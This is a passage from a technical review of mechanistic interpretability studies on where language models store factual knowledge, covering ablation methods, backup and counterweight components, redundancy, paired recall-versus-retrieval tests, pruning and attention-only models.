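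Ahmad and colleagues therefore fitted their lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then tested them at +½ and −½. The typical prediction was off by 9% of the component's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Joining neighboring measured points predicted the new ones better than the fitted lines did, so the results support a smooth response more than an exactly linear one. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

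Two further results suggest the coupling is built into the network. The same neurons responded in the versions of the models without instruction tuning. γ also tended to have a larger magnitude where a component's input weights aligned with the core's write vector, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.82. But that alignment predicted a component's ordinary effect about equally well, so it isn't specific evidence about γ.

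Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the audited responses, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. The interventions differ because a swap replaces one signal with another and need not shorten the residual stream. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, larger swaps made the stream longer.

Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and read the answer at one position. Judging a statement that already contains "Warsaw" is different from recalling the word. They chose the components for their truth-related write vectors, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere. They also say their results don't rule out components that have almost no link to the core in the ordinary run and become active only after an ablation.

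### Finding backups by removing the primaries first

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for components of that kind in the smallest GPT-2. They used the same kind of name-retrieval task as Li and Janson, with prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified three primary attention heads that copy the name and eight backup heads. Zeroing the three primary heads only lowered the logit difference between the names from 2.57 to 2.29. Zeroing the primary and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

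Their method scores every other head by comparing two ablations:

```
alone       = change in output when head u is zeroed
conditional = change in output when head u is zeroed
              after the primary heads are already zeroed

score(u) = size(conditional) − size(alone)
```

The subtraction matters because a head that is important in both conditions isn't a backup. When a documented backup was paired at random with another head, the backup scored higher 94% of the time. The best of the standard attribution scores, which estimate each head's importance in the intact model, reached 67%. Measuring how strongly each head attends to the name reached 96% without any ablation, but that requires knowing in advance what the backups do. Gong and colleagues also tried removing 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the primaries in depth and in how much their removal changed the output. The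 method's score then fell from 94% to about 40%, so it responds to which heads are missing and not merely to the amount of damage.

One experiment tested whether the backups were responsible for the repair by zeroing the primaries again while holding the eight backups at their ordinary outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. With normalization held fixed, the backups were easier to identify and kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

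### Are opposition and backup rival accounts?

The two accounts overlap. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its slope, and a component with a negative slope can still support the right answer in the ordinary run. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.2, E is 0.3 in the ordinary run and 0.5 at a neutral dose. Most people would call that component a backup. In GPT-2, Gong and colleagues' eight backups already gave the right name weak support before the ablation, with a combined contribution of +0.57, which rose to +1.68 afterward.

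These backups also responded gradually. When Gong and colleagues reduced the primaries' output in steps of 25%, the loss from also ablating a backup averaged 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increase is nearly linear, as the dose account predicts, with no sign of a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues tested their law on the same circuit, and seven of the ten heads they could test followed it, all with negative slopes. Earlier work had labeled five of those seven as backups.

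Whether a head appears to act as a backup sometimes depends on the method. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the direct contribution of head 6 in layer 10, a documented backup, tripled from 0.07 to 0.21. In Ahmad and colleagues' main analysis, the same head's slope was indistinguishable from zero, although all ten heads had reliable slopes when the team chose the reference activations differently. The two teams also intervened on different sets of primary heads and measured different effects.

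Evidence that distinct components are involved comes from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, who used the same kind of name-retrieval task. They split the response to zeroed retrieval heads into three parts: weaker opposition from heads that normally suppress the retrieved name, changes in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and normalization. The loss at the output is what remains of the removed contribution after subtracting these three. In the Pythia models, a family from 2023, they removed similar amounts at each size:

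| Model | Contribution removed | Weaker opposition | Other components | Normalization | Loss at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

Most of the recovery in the smallest model came from weaker opposition to the right name, while nearly all of it in the 1B model came from other components. Both models ended up favoring the right name slightly more than before the ablation.

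Gupta and colleagues then blocked the retrieval heads' output from reaching selected later heads, while the rest of the network still received it. The suppressing heads' opposition weakened, so they were responding directly to the retrieved signal. The backup heads barely responded, although they did when the retrieval heads were fully ablated, so they seem to depend on wider changes in the computation. In these models, standing opposition and backup therefore come from different components, even if a sloping line can summarize both.

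The 12B model offset much less of the damage, and 68% of the removed contribution was lost at the output. It still compensated for some of it, since the drop at the output rose from 0.58 to 1.02, more than the removed contribution, when Gupta and colleagues held its main backup heads and suppressing heads at their ordinary outputs. A component with the same direct effect can therefore look unimportant in a small model and important in a large one. This evidence concerns attention heads and names found in the prompt, so it applies only indirectly to feed-forward neurons and recalled facts.

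### Two neurons that cover for each other

Redundancy makes the effect of zeroing two neurons together differ from the sum of the effects of zeroing each alone. The difference depends on the measure and on how the neurons interact. Suppose "Warsaw" leads the next-best token by 3 logits, and neurons A and B can both promote it. In the first case, both neurons are active and each adds 2 to the lead. In the second, A adds 4 and B adds nothing, but if A is zeroed, B adds 4.

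| Zeroed | Lead if both are active | Lead if B is a backup for A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 |
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| A and B | −1 | −1 |

Accuracy is the same whether both neurons are active or one is a backup. In both cases, the model still answers "Warsaw" when either neuron is ablated alone and fails when both are ablated. The logit difference distinguishes the two cases. When both neurons are active, ablating either one lowers it by 2 logits and ablating both lowers it by 4. With a backup, ablating either one alone leaves it unchanged, but ablating both lowers it by 4.

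In the second case, B must be in a later block, because neurons in the same layer can't respond to one another's removal. This case is also harder to detect. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfect backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so no score built from those measurements can distinguish the two.

Ahmad and colleagues found a milder form of non-additivity in Mistral's two core neurons. Of nine components that normally opposed the verdict, four supported it when the researchers changed one core neuron alone, five when they changed the other, and eight when they changed both. At the two lowest doses reported, the average response to changing both neurons was also larger than the two separate responses combined.

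### Why random samples miss redundant neurons

Let d(A) and d(B) be the damage from zeroing each neuron alone, and d(AB) the damage from zeroing both. If a random mask zeroes each neuron independently with probability p, it zeroes only A with probability p(1 − p), only B with the same probability, and both with probability p². The expected damage is

p(1 − p) d(A) + p(1 − p) d(B) + p² d(AB)

which rearranges to

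p [d(A) + d(B)] + p² [d(AB) − d(A) − d(B)]

The first term measures the damage that single ablations can detect, and the second measures the interaction. For the backup pair above, the first term is zero and the expected damage is 4p². For one neuron that supplies all 4 logits without a backup, it is 4p. At p = 1%, the unprotected neuron's expected damage is 100 times as large, even though the answer depends on the same size of boost in both cases.

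The same reasoning gives the number of random masks needed to have a 95% chance of hitting both neurons at least once:

| Ablation fraction | One given neuron zeroed | Both given neurons zeroed | Masks needed to hit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 | about 1,200 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |

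Testing many facts at once helps only a little. If each of 10,000 facts had its own pair of neurons, either of which was enough to recall it, masking 1% of neurons would remove about one fact, compared with about 100 if each fact depended on a single neuron. A flat curve at small fractions therefore can't show that the neurons have nothing to do with the facts.

Zeroing a larger fraction of activations makes it more likely that an activation and those that could compensate for it are zeroed together. But Ji and colleagues' Llama model had already failed every benchmark by a ratio of 0.10, so a lost fact would be impossible to distinguish from the model's general failure.

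Testing every pair isn't practical either, since even the smallest GPT-2 has about 679 million pairs of feed-forward neurons. Conditional co-ablation avoids this by choosing one set of primaries and ablating each remaining component twice, once with the primaries intact and once with them ablated. Gong and colleagues needed 284 evaluations to test 141 heads this way. The method needs a primary to start from, however, and single ablations may not reveal one if its backup is good enough. The direct effect is a better starting point in that case, because neuron A adds 4 logits in the ordinary run whether or not B would replace it.

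## Telling lost knowledge from general damage

An ablation large enough to remove every redundant source of a fact also damages the model's other abilities. A model that can no longer follow a question will get "What is the capital of Poland?" wrong even if its weights still store the answer. A fall in factual accuracy is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the ablation removed facts. The order in which abilities fail is also unreliable evidence, since mathematics failed before multiple-choice knowledge even when the ablated neurons were chosen at random.

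A better test asks for the same fact in two ways under the same ablation. One prompt requires parametric recall: "What is the capital of Poland?" The other allows in-context retrieval, because it begins with "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and then asks the same question. Both require the model to read the question and produce "Warsaw", but only the first forces it to get the word from its weights. The quantity of interest is

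recall-specific loss = drop in recall − drop in retrieval

In this invented example, two ablations do equal harm to recall:

| | Recall | Retrieval | Recall-specific loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation A | 80% → 40% | 80% → 75% | 40 − 5 = 35 points |
| Ablation B | 80% → 40% | 80% → 40% | 40 − 40 = 0 points |

Ablation B looks like general damage. Ablation A removed something that recall needs more than retrieval does.

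### When one task starts out easier

The subtraction works only if the two tasks are about equally hard, and retrieval is usually easier. Suppose a prompt's lead is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong answer's logit, so the model is right when the lead is positive. The leads on recall prompts are spread evenly from −1 to 4, so the intact model gets 80% of them right. The leads on retrieval prompts run from 3 to 8, so it gets 100% right. Suppose also that an ablation does only general damage, lowering every lead by the same amount.

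| Subtracted from every lead | Recall | Retrieval | "Recall-specific loss" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% | |
| 3 | 20% | 100% | 60 points |
| 6 | 0% | 40% | 20 points |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | −20 points |

Nothing in this example is specific to recall, yet the measure goes from 60 points to −20. At a damage of 3, a ceiling effect hides the damage to retrieval. Its leads have shrunk but are all still positive, so its accuracy hasn't dropped. At 6, recall has already reached the floor, while retrieval is still falling.

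Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing prompts on which the intact model does equally well in both tasks, testing several levels of damage, and comparing leads as well as accuracy. Comparing leads doesn't fully solve the problem, because if an ablation halves every lead instead of subtracting a constant, the lead shrinks by more logits on the easier task.

Reporting relative drops instead of absolute ones can also change the conclusion. If recall falls from 40% to 20% and retrieval from 100% to 70%, retrieval loses more percentage points, but recall loses a larger share of its starting accuracy.

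### A difference of one character

In the best-known paired experiment, reported in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave models a list of colored objects and asked for the color of one of them. Each prompt began with a solved example. If the example's answer was "silver", the model had to reply "brown", which it could copy from the list. If the example's answer was "Silver", it had to reply "Brown", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. The two versions differed by one character, so they were closely matched in length, wording and required reasoning.

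They then removed whole feed-forward layers from the top of the model downward, a sixth of them at a time. With 24 layers gone from BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, accuracy fell by 17% when the answer was in the prompt and by 73%, to 1%, when it was not. The 73% must be in percentage points, since accuracy ended at 1%, so the intact model got about 74% right. The loss specific to recall is then about 56 points, and it could be an underestimate, because accuracy without the answer in the prompt had almost no room left to fall.

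This is strong evidence that the removed layers mattered more for one version than for the other. It is less clear whether the result concerns facts, because the missing knowledge was how to capitalize a color. Merullo and colleagues ran a second test with the capitals of 248 countries and territories, in which the easier version included the answer. The pattern was similar, but they acknowledge that including the answer makes the task much easier, so this test has the ceiling problem again.

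The order of removal also matters, because the experiment removed entire layers starting from the end of the model, rather than a random sample of neurons. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues multiplied the residual stream by the unembedding after each layer to see which token ranked highest. For a question about Poland's capital, "Warsaw" ranked first from layer 16 onward when the prompt contained it, and from layer 19 onward when it did not. Removing layers from the end therefore deletes the step that produces a recalled answer before the step that copies one from the prompt. Some of the gap may reflect the layer at which each answer appears, regardless of what the removed layers store.

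In a further experiment, researchers saved the output of feed-forward layer 19 on the Poland prompt and used it to replace the outputs of layers 18 to 23 on nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The saved vector tended to promote "Beijing". Across the countries tested, the right capital rose from roughly 10th place to 3rd on average, and it came first 21.3% of the time. So the layer's output was at least partly a general step from a country to its capital. Removing such a step would make the model fail to recall many capitals at once, even if the layer stored no individual capital.

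### Making the prompt contradict memory

When the prompt states a true answer, the model can still get it from memory, so the task doesn't test only retrieval from the prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by putting a made-up answer in the prompt and counting only that answer as correct. They pruned four OPT and LLaMA models of 13 to 33 billion parameters, permanently setting some of their weights to zero. Their method removes the weights that least affect each layer's output, then adjusts the rest, so it is much gentler than random ablation. The table gives the largest share of weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

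| Questions | Source of the answer | Removable weights |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no evidence | Weights | 30% |
| WebQuestions, no evidence | Weights | 40% |
| TriviaQA, true evidence | Prompt or weights | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, true evidence | Prompt or weights | 60% |
| DisentQA, made-up evidence | Prompt only | 70% |

The models tolerated the most pruning on the task where memory couldn't help. Jin and colleagues also tested whether this difference arose because some tasks were easier. They gave the models 32 labeled examples from which to learn a rule for classifying lists of numbers, then lengthened the lists until the task was almost unlearnable. Performance still held up under heavy pruning.

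Most of these results come from pruning attention and feed-forward layers together, but Jin and colleagues pruned one type at a time in LLaMA-13B. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced accuracy on TriviaQA by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. The feed-forward layers have about twice as many weights, so more weights were removed from them. But the same was true in the number-classification task, where pruning either type of layer had about the same effect. The larger drop in recall is therefore hard to attribute to the number of weights alone.

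Jin and colleagues also found the same pattern in smaller models trained from scratch, with nothing removed, which supports a rival explanation. Going from a 30-billion-parameter OPT model to a 13-billion-parameter one reduced recall by more than 5%, but on questions with true evidence in the prompt, even a 6.7-billion-parameter model stayed within 5% of the 30-billion-parameter one. They conjecture that the parameters needed to store facts grow with the number of facts, while learning from the prompt can reuse a smaller set. If so, almost any loss of capacity would hurt recall first, and recall's fragility wouldn't show which layers hold the facts.

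Retrieval from the prompt sometimes improves after damage. Pruning raised the accuracy of OPT-30B on made-up evidence by 9.7%. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, show how this can happen. They trained a two-layer model on sequences in which a trigger token was followed half the time by a target that varied between sequences, and otherwise by the same meaningless token. The intact model learned to predict the meaningless token about half the time. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the model predicted the target with probability about 0.98. The layer had learned to predict the meaningless token after the trigger, which competed with retrieving the target from the prompt.

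The same competition can affect recall. Given the prompt "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B originally assigned a probability of 0.499 to "the" and 0.079 to "Spain". Trimming the feed-forward weights to their strongest components lowered "the" to 0.027 and raised "Spain" to 0.300. Chen and colleagues count this prompt as reasoning from context, because the model has to combine the subject with the relation, but "Spain" isn't in the prompt and must come from the weights. An ablation can thus make the right answer more probable while destroying something else. In a paired test, removing competing answers in this way could hide real damage to either task.

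### What else fails along with recall

A recall-specific loss means that recall fell more than retrieval. Other abilities may have fallen too, and testing for that requires other tasks. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) included several such tasks in its tests of an edit to three late feed-forward layers of OLMo 2 7B. The edit was meant to stop the model from reciting training text. The researchers split the gate and up matrices into components and estimated how sharply the model's loss on general text would curve if each one changed. They then removed the components with low curvature and kept those with high curvature, which many texts rely on.

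| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Mathematics fell further than the scores in the second and third rows, so comparing only those two rows would give the false impression that the edit had removed only factual knowledge. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic is either memorized or depends on narrowly used directions in the weights. On either reading, the edit affected components that few inputs share, and more than factual recall depended on them. Common facts also survived better than rare ones. Accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely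 changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value.

*MemoryLLM*, by Jaiswal and colleagues, tests feed-forward output more directly. They multiplied the output of every feed-forward layer by a factor α. In their models, these layers receive only the current token's embedding. Lowering α to 0.5 shrinks each output as much as randomly zeroing half the neurons does on average, but without the noise. At that setting, their 1-billion-parameter model's scores fell by 31% to 70% on tasks they classed as recall and by 1% to 11% on tasks they classed as reasoning.

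Those percentages are relative to the full score, which flatters tasks where guessing already earns a lot. The last column below corrects for that:

| Task | Score from guessing | α = 1 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.5 | Margin over guessing lost at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (recall) | 0.25 | 0.516 | 0.441 | 0.317 | 75% |
| HellaSwag (reasoning) | 0.25 | 0.372 | 0.375 | 0.330 | 35% |
| PIQA (reasoning) | 0.50 | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.680 | 11% |
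| Winogrande (reasoning) | 0.50 | 0.523 | 0.518 | 0.501 | 95% |

The 4% drop on Winogrande is weak evidence either way, because the intact model scored barely above chance and had little room to fall. At α = 0.5, perplexity on Wikipedia text also more than doubled, from 24.3 to 53.7, so general damage was severe.

The column for 0.8 is more informative. Perplexity had risen by only 5% and scores on HellaSwag and PIQA hadn't fallen, but accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Easy had already lost 28% of its margin over guessing. This is evidence that the loss is specific to some tasks. It is weaker evidence about recall, because the tasks differ in much more than whether the answer is in the prompt. PIQA's questions about everyday physical situations, for example, also require knowledge. The architecture also limits what the result can show about recall. A layer that receives only the token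 "Poland" can return something about Poland, but it can't look up the capital in particular, because it has no access to the question.

For comparison, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) tested Engram, a module built as a memory, which looks up stored vectors and feeds them into an otherwise ordinary model. With the module's output switched off, the model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual benchmarks and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The gap is wide, but the paper focuses on these two groups because they were the extremes. It also warns that switching the module off adds noise, because the model never trained without it. Engram is not a feed-forward layer, and the result doesn't show where a standard model stores its facts.

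### Memory against context in a single prompt

Another design avoids comparing two tasks by having one prompt support two answers. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave vision-language models a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked where it is. They named the building, person or artwork in some prompts and showed a picture of it in others. For each model, they kept only cases in which it recognized the picture and recalled the true fact when nothing contradicted it. They measured

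M = log P(remembered answer) − log P(answer in the prompt)

If an ablation multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, M doesn't change, so this kind of general damage cancels out.

Gemma 3 12B gave the remembered country, rather than the one in the prompt, for 2% of buildings when the prompt named them and for 83% when it showed pictures of them. Paraselli and colleagues then ablated five consecutive feed-forward layers at the positions of the name or picture. Ablating early or middle layers moved M strongly toward the answer in the prompt when the prompt used a picture, but changed M much less when it used a name.

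Like the logit difference, M is based on only two answers, so Paraselli and colleagues also counted responses that matched neither. These were rare in Gemma and Qwen. They became more common in Ministral, but the trend was the same after the team excluded them. This check takes little extra work, and accuracy on its own can't replace it, because "Tokyo" and "the the the" would both simply count as wrong answers.

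A second experiment suggests that the effect for names was small because reading the false statement had already weakened what the feed-forward layers contributed, leaving less to ablate. When Paraselli and colleagues stopped the positions of the name from attending to the statement, the models moved strongly toward the remembered answer. Restoring the feed-forward outputs from the ordinary run removed most of that shift. The small effect therefore need not mean that feed-forward layers don't supply remembered facts about named things. Blocking attention changed little for pictures, probably because the models take more layers to work out what a picture shows, and by then the statement can no longer interfere.

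This complicates the standard paired test. If a prompt that contains the answer also reduces the feed-forward contribution, ablating those layers will do little harm to retrieval, even when the same layers would otherwise have supplied the fact. Retrieval is then not a neutral measure of general damage. How often this happens with true statements is unknown, since every statement in this study was false. The effect also varied by relation. Ablating the same layers did not move answers about birth years toward the prompt.

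### Learning from examples also needs these layers

Experiments on OPT-66B, a 2022 model with 64 feed-forward layers, count against the neat division that the results so far could suggest, in which feed-forward layers handle recall and attention layers handle the prompt. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) removed each layer separately and recorded how much accuracy fell on 14 tasks. They then removed layers cumulatively in steps of 10%, starting with the least important.

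With no solved examples in the prompt, average accuracy held until about 20% of the feed-forward layers were removed, but with one or five examples it began to drop sharply after 10%. If these layers only recalled stored knowledge, adding examples should have made the model less dependent on them. Removing layers one at a time gave similar evidence. With no examples or one, removing any one of the first 30 feed-forward layers left accuracy on most tasks unharmed or slightly higher, but with five examples, some early layers mattered for most tasks.

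The difference between 10% and 20% is only about six layers, which was the step size of the tests. The model may also have scored higher with examples, so its score had further to fall. When Bansal and colleagues removed attention heads as well, the contrast nearly vanished. Removing 20% of the feed-forward layers and 60% of the heads lowered the score by 4 points with five examples, and removing 20% and 70% lowered it by 5 points with none. The result is enough to reject the idea that work on the prompt doesn't need feed-forward layers, but it is weak evidence of how much more it needs them.

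It also doesn't directly contradict the BLOOM experiment. Solved examples indicate what kind of answer is needed, but they don't contain the answer to the new question. Completing "Dogs bark, lions roar, ducks" still requires stored knowledge about ducks. Copying "brown" from a list is a much narrower skill, and it may be among the few that still work without the later feed-forward layers.

### Models that never had feed-forward layers

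Every removal described so far was done on a model that had already been trained. Its attention layers had learned their weights alongside the feed-forward layers, so removing the feed-forward layers breaks computations that depended on both. The damage shows what this particular model relies on, but not whether another model could do the same job without feed-forward layers, because the damaged model can't adapt to the loss without further training.

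Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models without feed-forward layers from the start. The main model has 20 layers and 24 million parameters. Leaving out a component changes the parameter count, computation and depth at once, so they compared the main model with three standard models, each matched on one of these. Loss is in nats, the unit of log-perplexity, and the last column gives the difference converted to perplexity.

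| Standard model matched on | Its parameters | Its lead in loss | Perplexity without feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (20 layers) | 87 million | 0.470 | 60% higher |
| Training computation | 43 million | 0.263 | 30% higher |
| Parameters | 24 million | about 0.006 | 0.6% higher |

The 0.47-nat gap at matched depth most resembles an ablation result, but the standard model in that comparison has more than three times as many parameters. When Ndubuaku and colleagues put the same number of parameters into more attention layers, the gap almost closed. In these small models, the feed-forward layers mostly provided capacity that attention layers could supply instead.

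They then looked at which parts of the text the remaining gap comes from. They used the models matched on parameters, so the breakdown doesn't apply to the 0.47. Each training document consists of a question, reasoning and an answer. After 31 billion tokens of training, the gap per token was about five times as large on the question as on the text overall. After 105 billion, the attention-only model was slightly ahead on reasoning and answers, and behind only on questions. The question comes first, so the model has little earlier text to draw on and has to rely on its weights.

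Ndubuaku and colleagues interpret this as a deficit in parametric recall, which is a broad use of the term. Predicting how a question will be worded takes knowledge of what people tend to ask, which isn't the same as knowing that Warsaw is Poland's capital. The measurements refuted the researchers' original prediction that the gap would be largest on the answers to memorization exercises. By the end of training, the attention-only model was ahead on those answers too. Both models had already seen almost all of the documents in this breakdown, so the result shows that attention layers can store what they were trained on, but it doesn't test new material.

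The revised account correctly predicted one result in advance. Ordinary web text is dense with knowledge and offers less context to copy from, so a matched pair of models trained on it should show a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats. The measured gap was 0.040 nats.

Results from the same two models are a reason for caution in labeling tasks as "recall". On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the standard model led by 0.134 to 0.111 when both were trained on the synthetic question-and-answer documents, but the attention-only model led by 0.203 to 0.181 when both were trained on web text. Ndubuaku and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with this kind of text can infer the word from the passage, while an unfamiliar one has to rely on its weights. LAMBADA also had the largest drop of the "recall" tasks in *MemoryLLM*, at 70%, so part of that drop may have been lost skill at using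 the passage.

None of these models had more than 87 million parameters, and they scored at chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. No one has yet tested whether attention layers could take over as much factual storage in a model that holds thousands of times more facts.

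## Which layers and which tokens matter for recall

To find where in its computation a model recalls a fact, researchers zero activations in only a few neighboring layers or at only one token, then repeat this at other layers or tokens. Zeroing activations throughout the model can't show where recall happens.

Haviv and colleagues zeroed feed-forward activations in a few layers at a time. They used 100 idioms that the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium had completed correctly, drawn from a set they had collected to test memory. They ranked the 4,096 neurons in each layer by activation size times write vector length. For every group of up to three consecutive layers, they then ran the model once with the top 10 neurons in each of those layers set to zero, and once with the other 4,086 set to zero.

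Zeroing those 4,086 neurons in the first layer changed the predicted word for all 100 idioms, and the right word fell from first place to beyond 6,000th. In layers 2 to 4, the same ablation lowered the right word by about 60 places. The share of changed predictions dropped steeply over the first 10 layers and more slowly after that. From layer 11 upward, the right word usually stayed in first place, but its probability fell by up to 33%.

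This fits what Haviv and colleagues found when they multiplied the residual stream by the unembedding matrix after each layer, without ablating anything. In the lower layers, the correct word rose toward the top rank while its probability stayed near zero. In the upper layers, its probability rose sharply. Facts that the model completed correctly followed the same two phases, but the ablations tested only idioms. Self-repair may also hide some of the upper layers' contribution.

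### Many small terms

Outside the first layer, zeroing the 10 largest contributors did much less damage than zeroing all the others. That matters for random ablation, because a random draw consists almost entirely of small contributors. A random 1% of a 4,096-neuron layer is 41 neurons, and it includes none of the top 10 about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). A random 10% contains, on average, one of the top 10 and 409 others.

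Neurons that look negligible one at a time can together outweigh the largest ones. The GPT-2 averages given earlier were 1.3 logits for each of a layer's ten largest neurons and 0.01 for a random one. If those averages held across a layer of 4,096 neurons, the top 10 would add 13 logits and the rest about 41. The second figure is rough, and a boost that all tokens share doesn't change the prediction.

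The idiom experiment zeroed 4,086 of 4,096 neurons, nearly the whole layer, so it doesn't measure how much damage zeroing a random 10% would do. In the rough calculation above, zeroing a tenth of the small contributors would remove only about 4 of their 41 logits, which might leave many answers unchanged. The small contributors could therefore be essential as a group even if the curve is flat at small ablation fractions.

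### Zeroing at the subject's last token

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) also restricted the ablation by position. They chose the last token of the subject because it is the only subject token that can attend to the whole name. For example, GPT-2 splits "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and only "nea" comes after the other three.

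"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J on about 1,200 factual prompts each, all of which the model answered correctly. One test zeroed the entire output of ten consecutive feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, and a separate test did the same for ten attention layers. Each test then took the vector at that position from a later layer (layer 40 in GPT-2), multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The paper defines the attributes rate as the share of those tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning the subject, after removing common words.

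Without any layers canceled, this rate reached nearly 50% in the upper layers. Canceling early feed-forward layers lowered it by about 88% on average, while canceling attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed similar trends.

The attributes rate measures how many of the top 50 tokens in the subject's vector are related to the subject, not whether the model answers correctly. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor", but for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia". The answer to the prompt usually isn't prominent either. In the cases where a later attention layer picked it out, its average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000. The 88% drop therefore shows that the vector lost words related to the subject, but not that the model stopped answering 88% of the questions.

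### Enrichment, then extraction

Geva and colleagues propose that recall takes three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many attributes of the subject.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, such as "capital of", to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses that information to extract the one attribute the prompt asks for.

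To test the second and third steps, they stopped the prompt's last token from attending to other tokens, in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Some of this drop was unrelated to facts, because blocking attention to the first token of a text harms these models whatever the token is. When the last token could still attend to the first one, blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%.

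They also looked for the layer that supplies the answer. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, multiplying at least one attention layer's output at the last token by the unembedding matrix gave the highest score to the model's eventual answer. The figure for feed-forward layers was 31.3%. Extraction also depends on enrichment of the subject's vectors. When the attention layers had to read those vectors from an early layer, the share of prompts for which an attention layer's top token was the answer fell by up to half.

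This account distinguishes the layers needed for recall from the weights that connect the subject to the answer. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events, an attention head's own weights mapped a token of the subject to the answer. Ablating early feed-forward layers could stop the model from giving such an answer even though part of the association is in the attention weights.

Later work found similar stages in other models. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the attention test on English and non-English prompts and found the largest drops in layers 10 to 20, for both subject and relation tokens. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, studied Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal activations and marked the layers where their accuracy rose fastest as the site of "fact lookup". This method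 can show where the sport becomes readable, but it can't identify the weights that supplied it. For a broader set of facts, they first found the components that write the answer directly, then the feed-forward layers that affect the answer through those components.

### Spoiled inputs

In both the idiom and subject-token experiments, ablating early layers hurts most, but this does not by itself show that facts are stored there. Every later layer reads the residual stream, so early damage also corrupts the input of everything that follows. In a 24-layer model, ablating layer 1 alters the input of 23 later layers, compared with four for layer 20.

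Early outputs also make up more of the stream. Suppose the embedding and every layer's output have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. After k layers the stream has length √(k + 1), so removing layer k's output changes the next layer's input by

1 / √(k + 1)

of its length. That is 71% for layer 1 and 22% for layer 20. Early ablations would then do more damage even if every layer contributed equally to recall.

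The first layer is an especially poor place to look for facts. *Copy Suppression* (2023) removed each token's embedding from GPT-2 Small's residual stream just after the first feed-forward layer had added its output. Average loss on 3,000 documents barely changed, going from 3.047 to 3.044, because the later layers could get the token information they needed from the first block's output. Zeroing the first feed-forward layer in such a model therefore comes close to hiding the words of the prompt, which is probably why it changed every idiom in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

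Ablating early layers also breaks abilities that need no stored facts. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) located a subnetwork in the early feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small and Medium that computes whether a noun is singular or plural. Ablating it destroyed the models' ability to choose the matching verb form, while ablating random subnetworks of the same size had little effect. An early layer can therefore be essential for a specific computation without storing the facts that prompts about capitals or idioms test.

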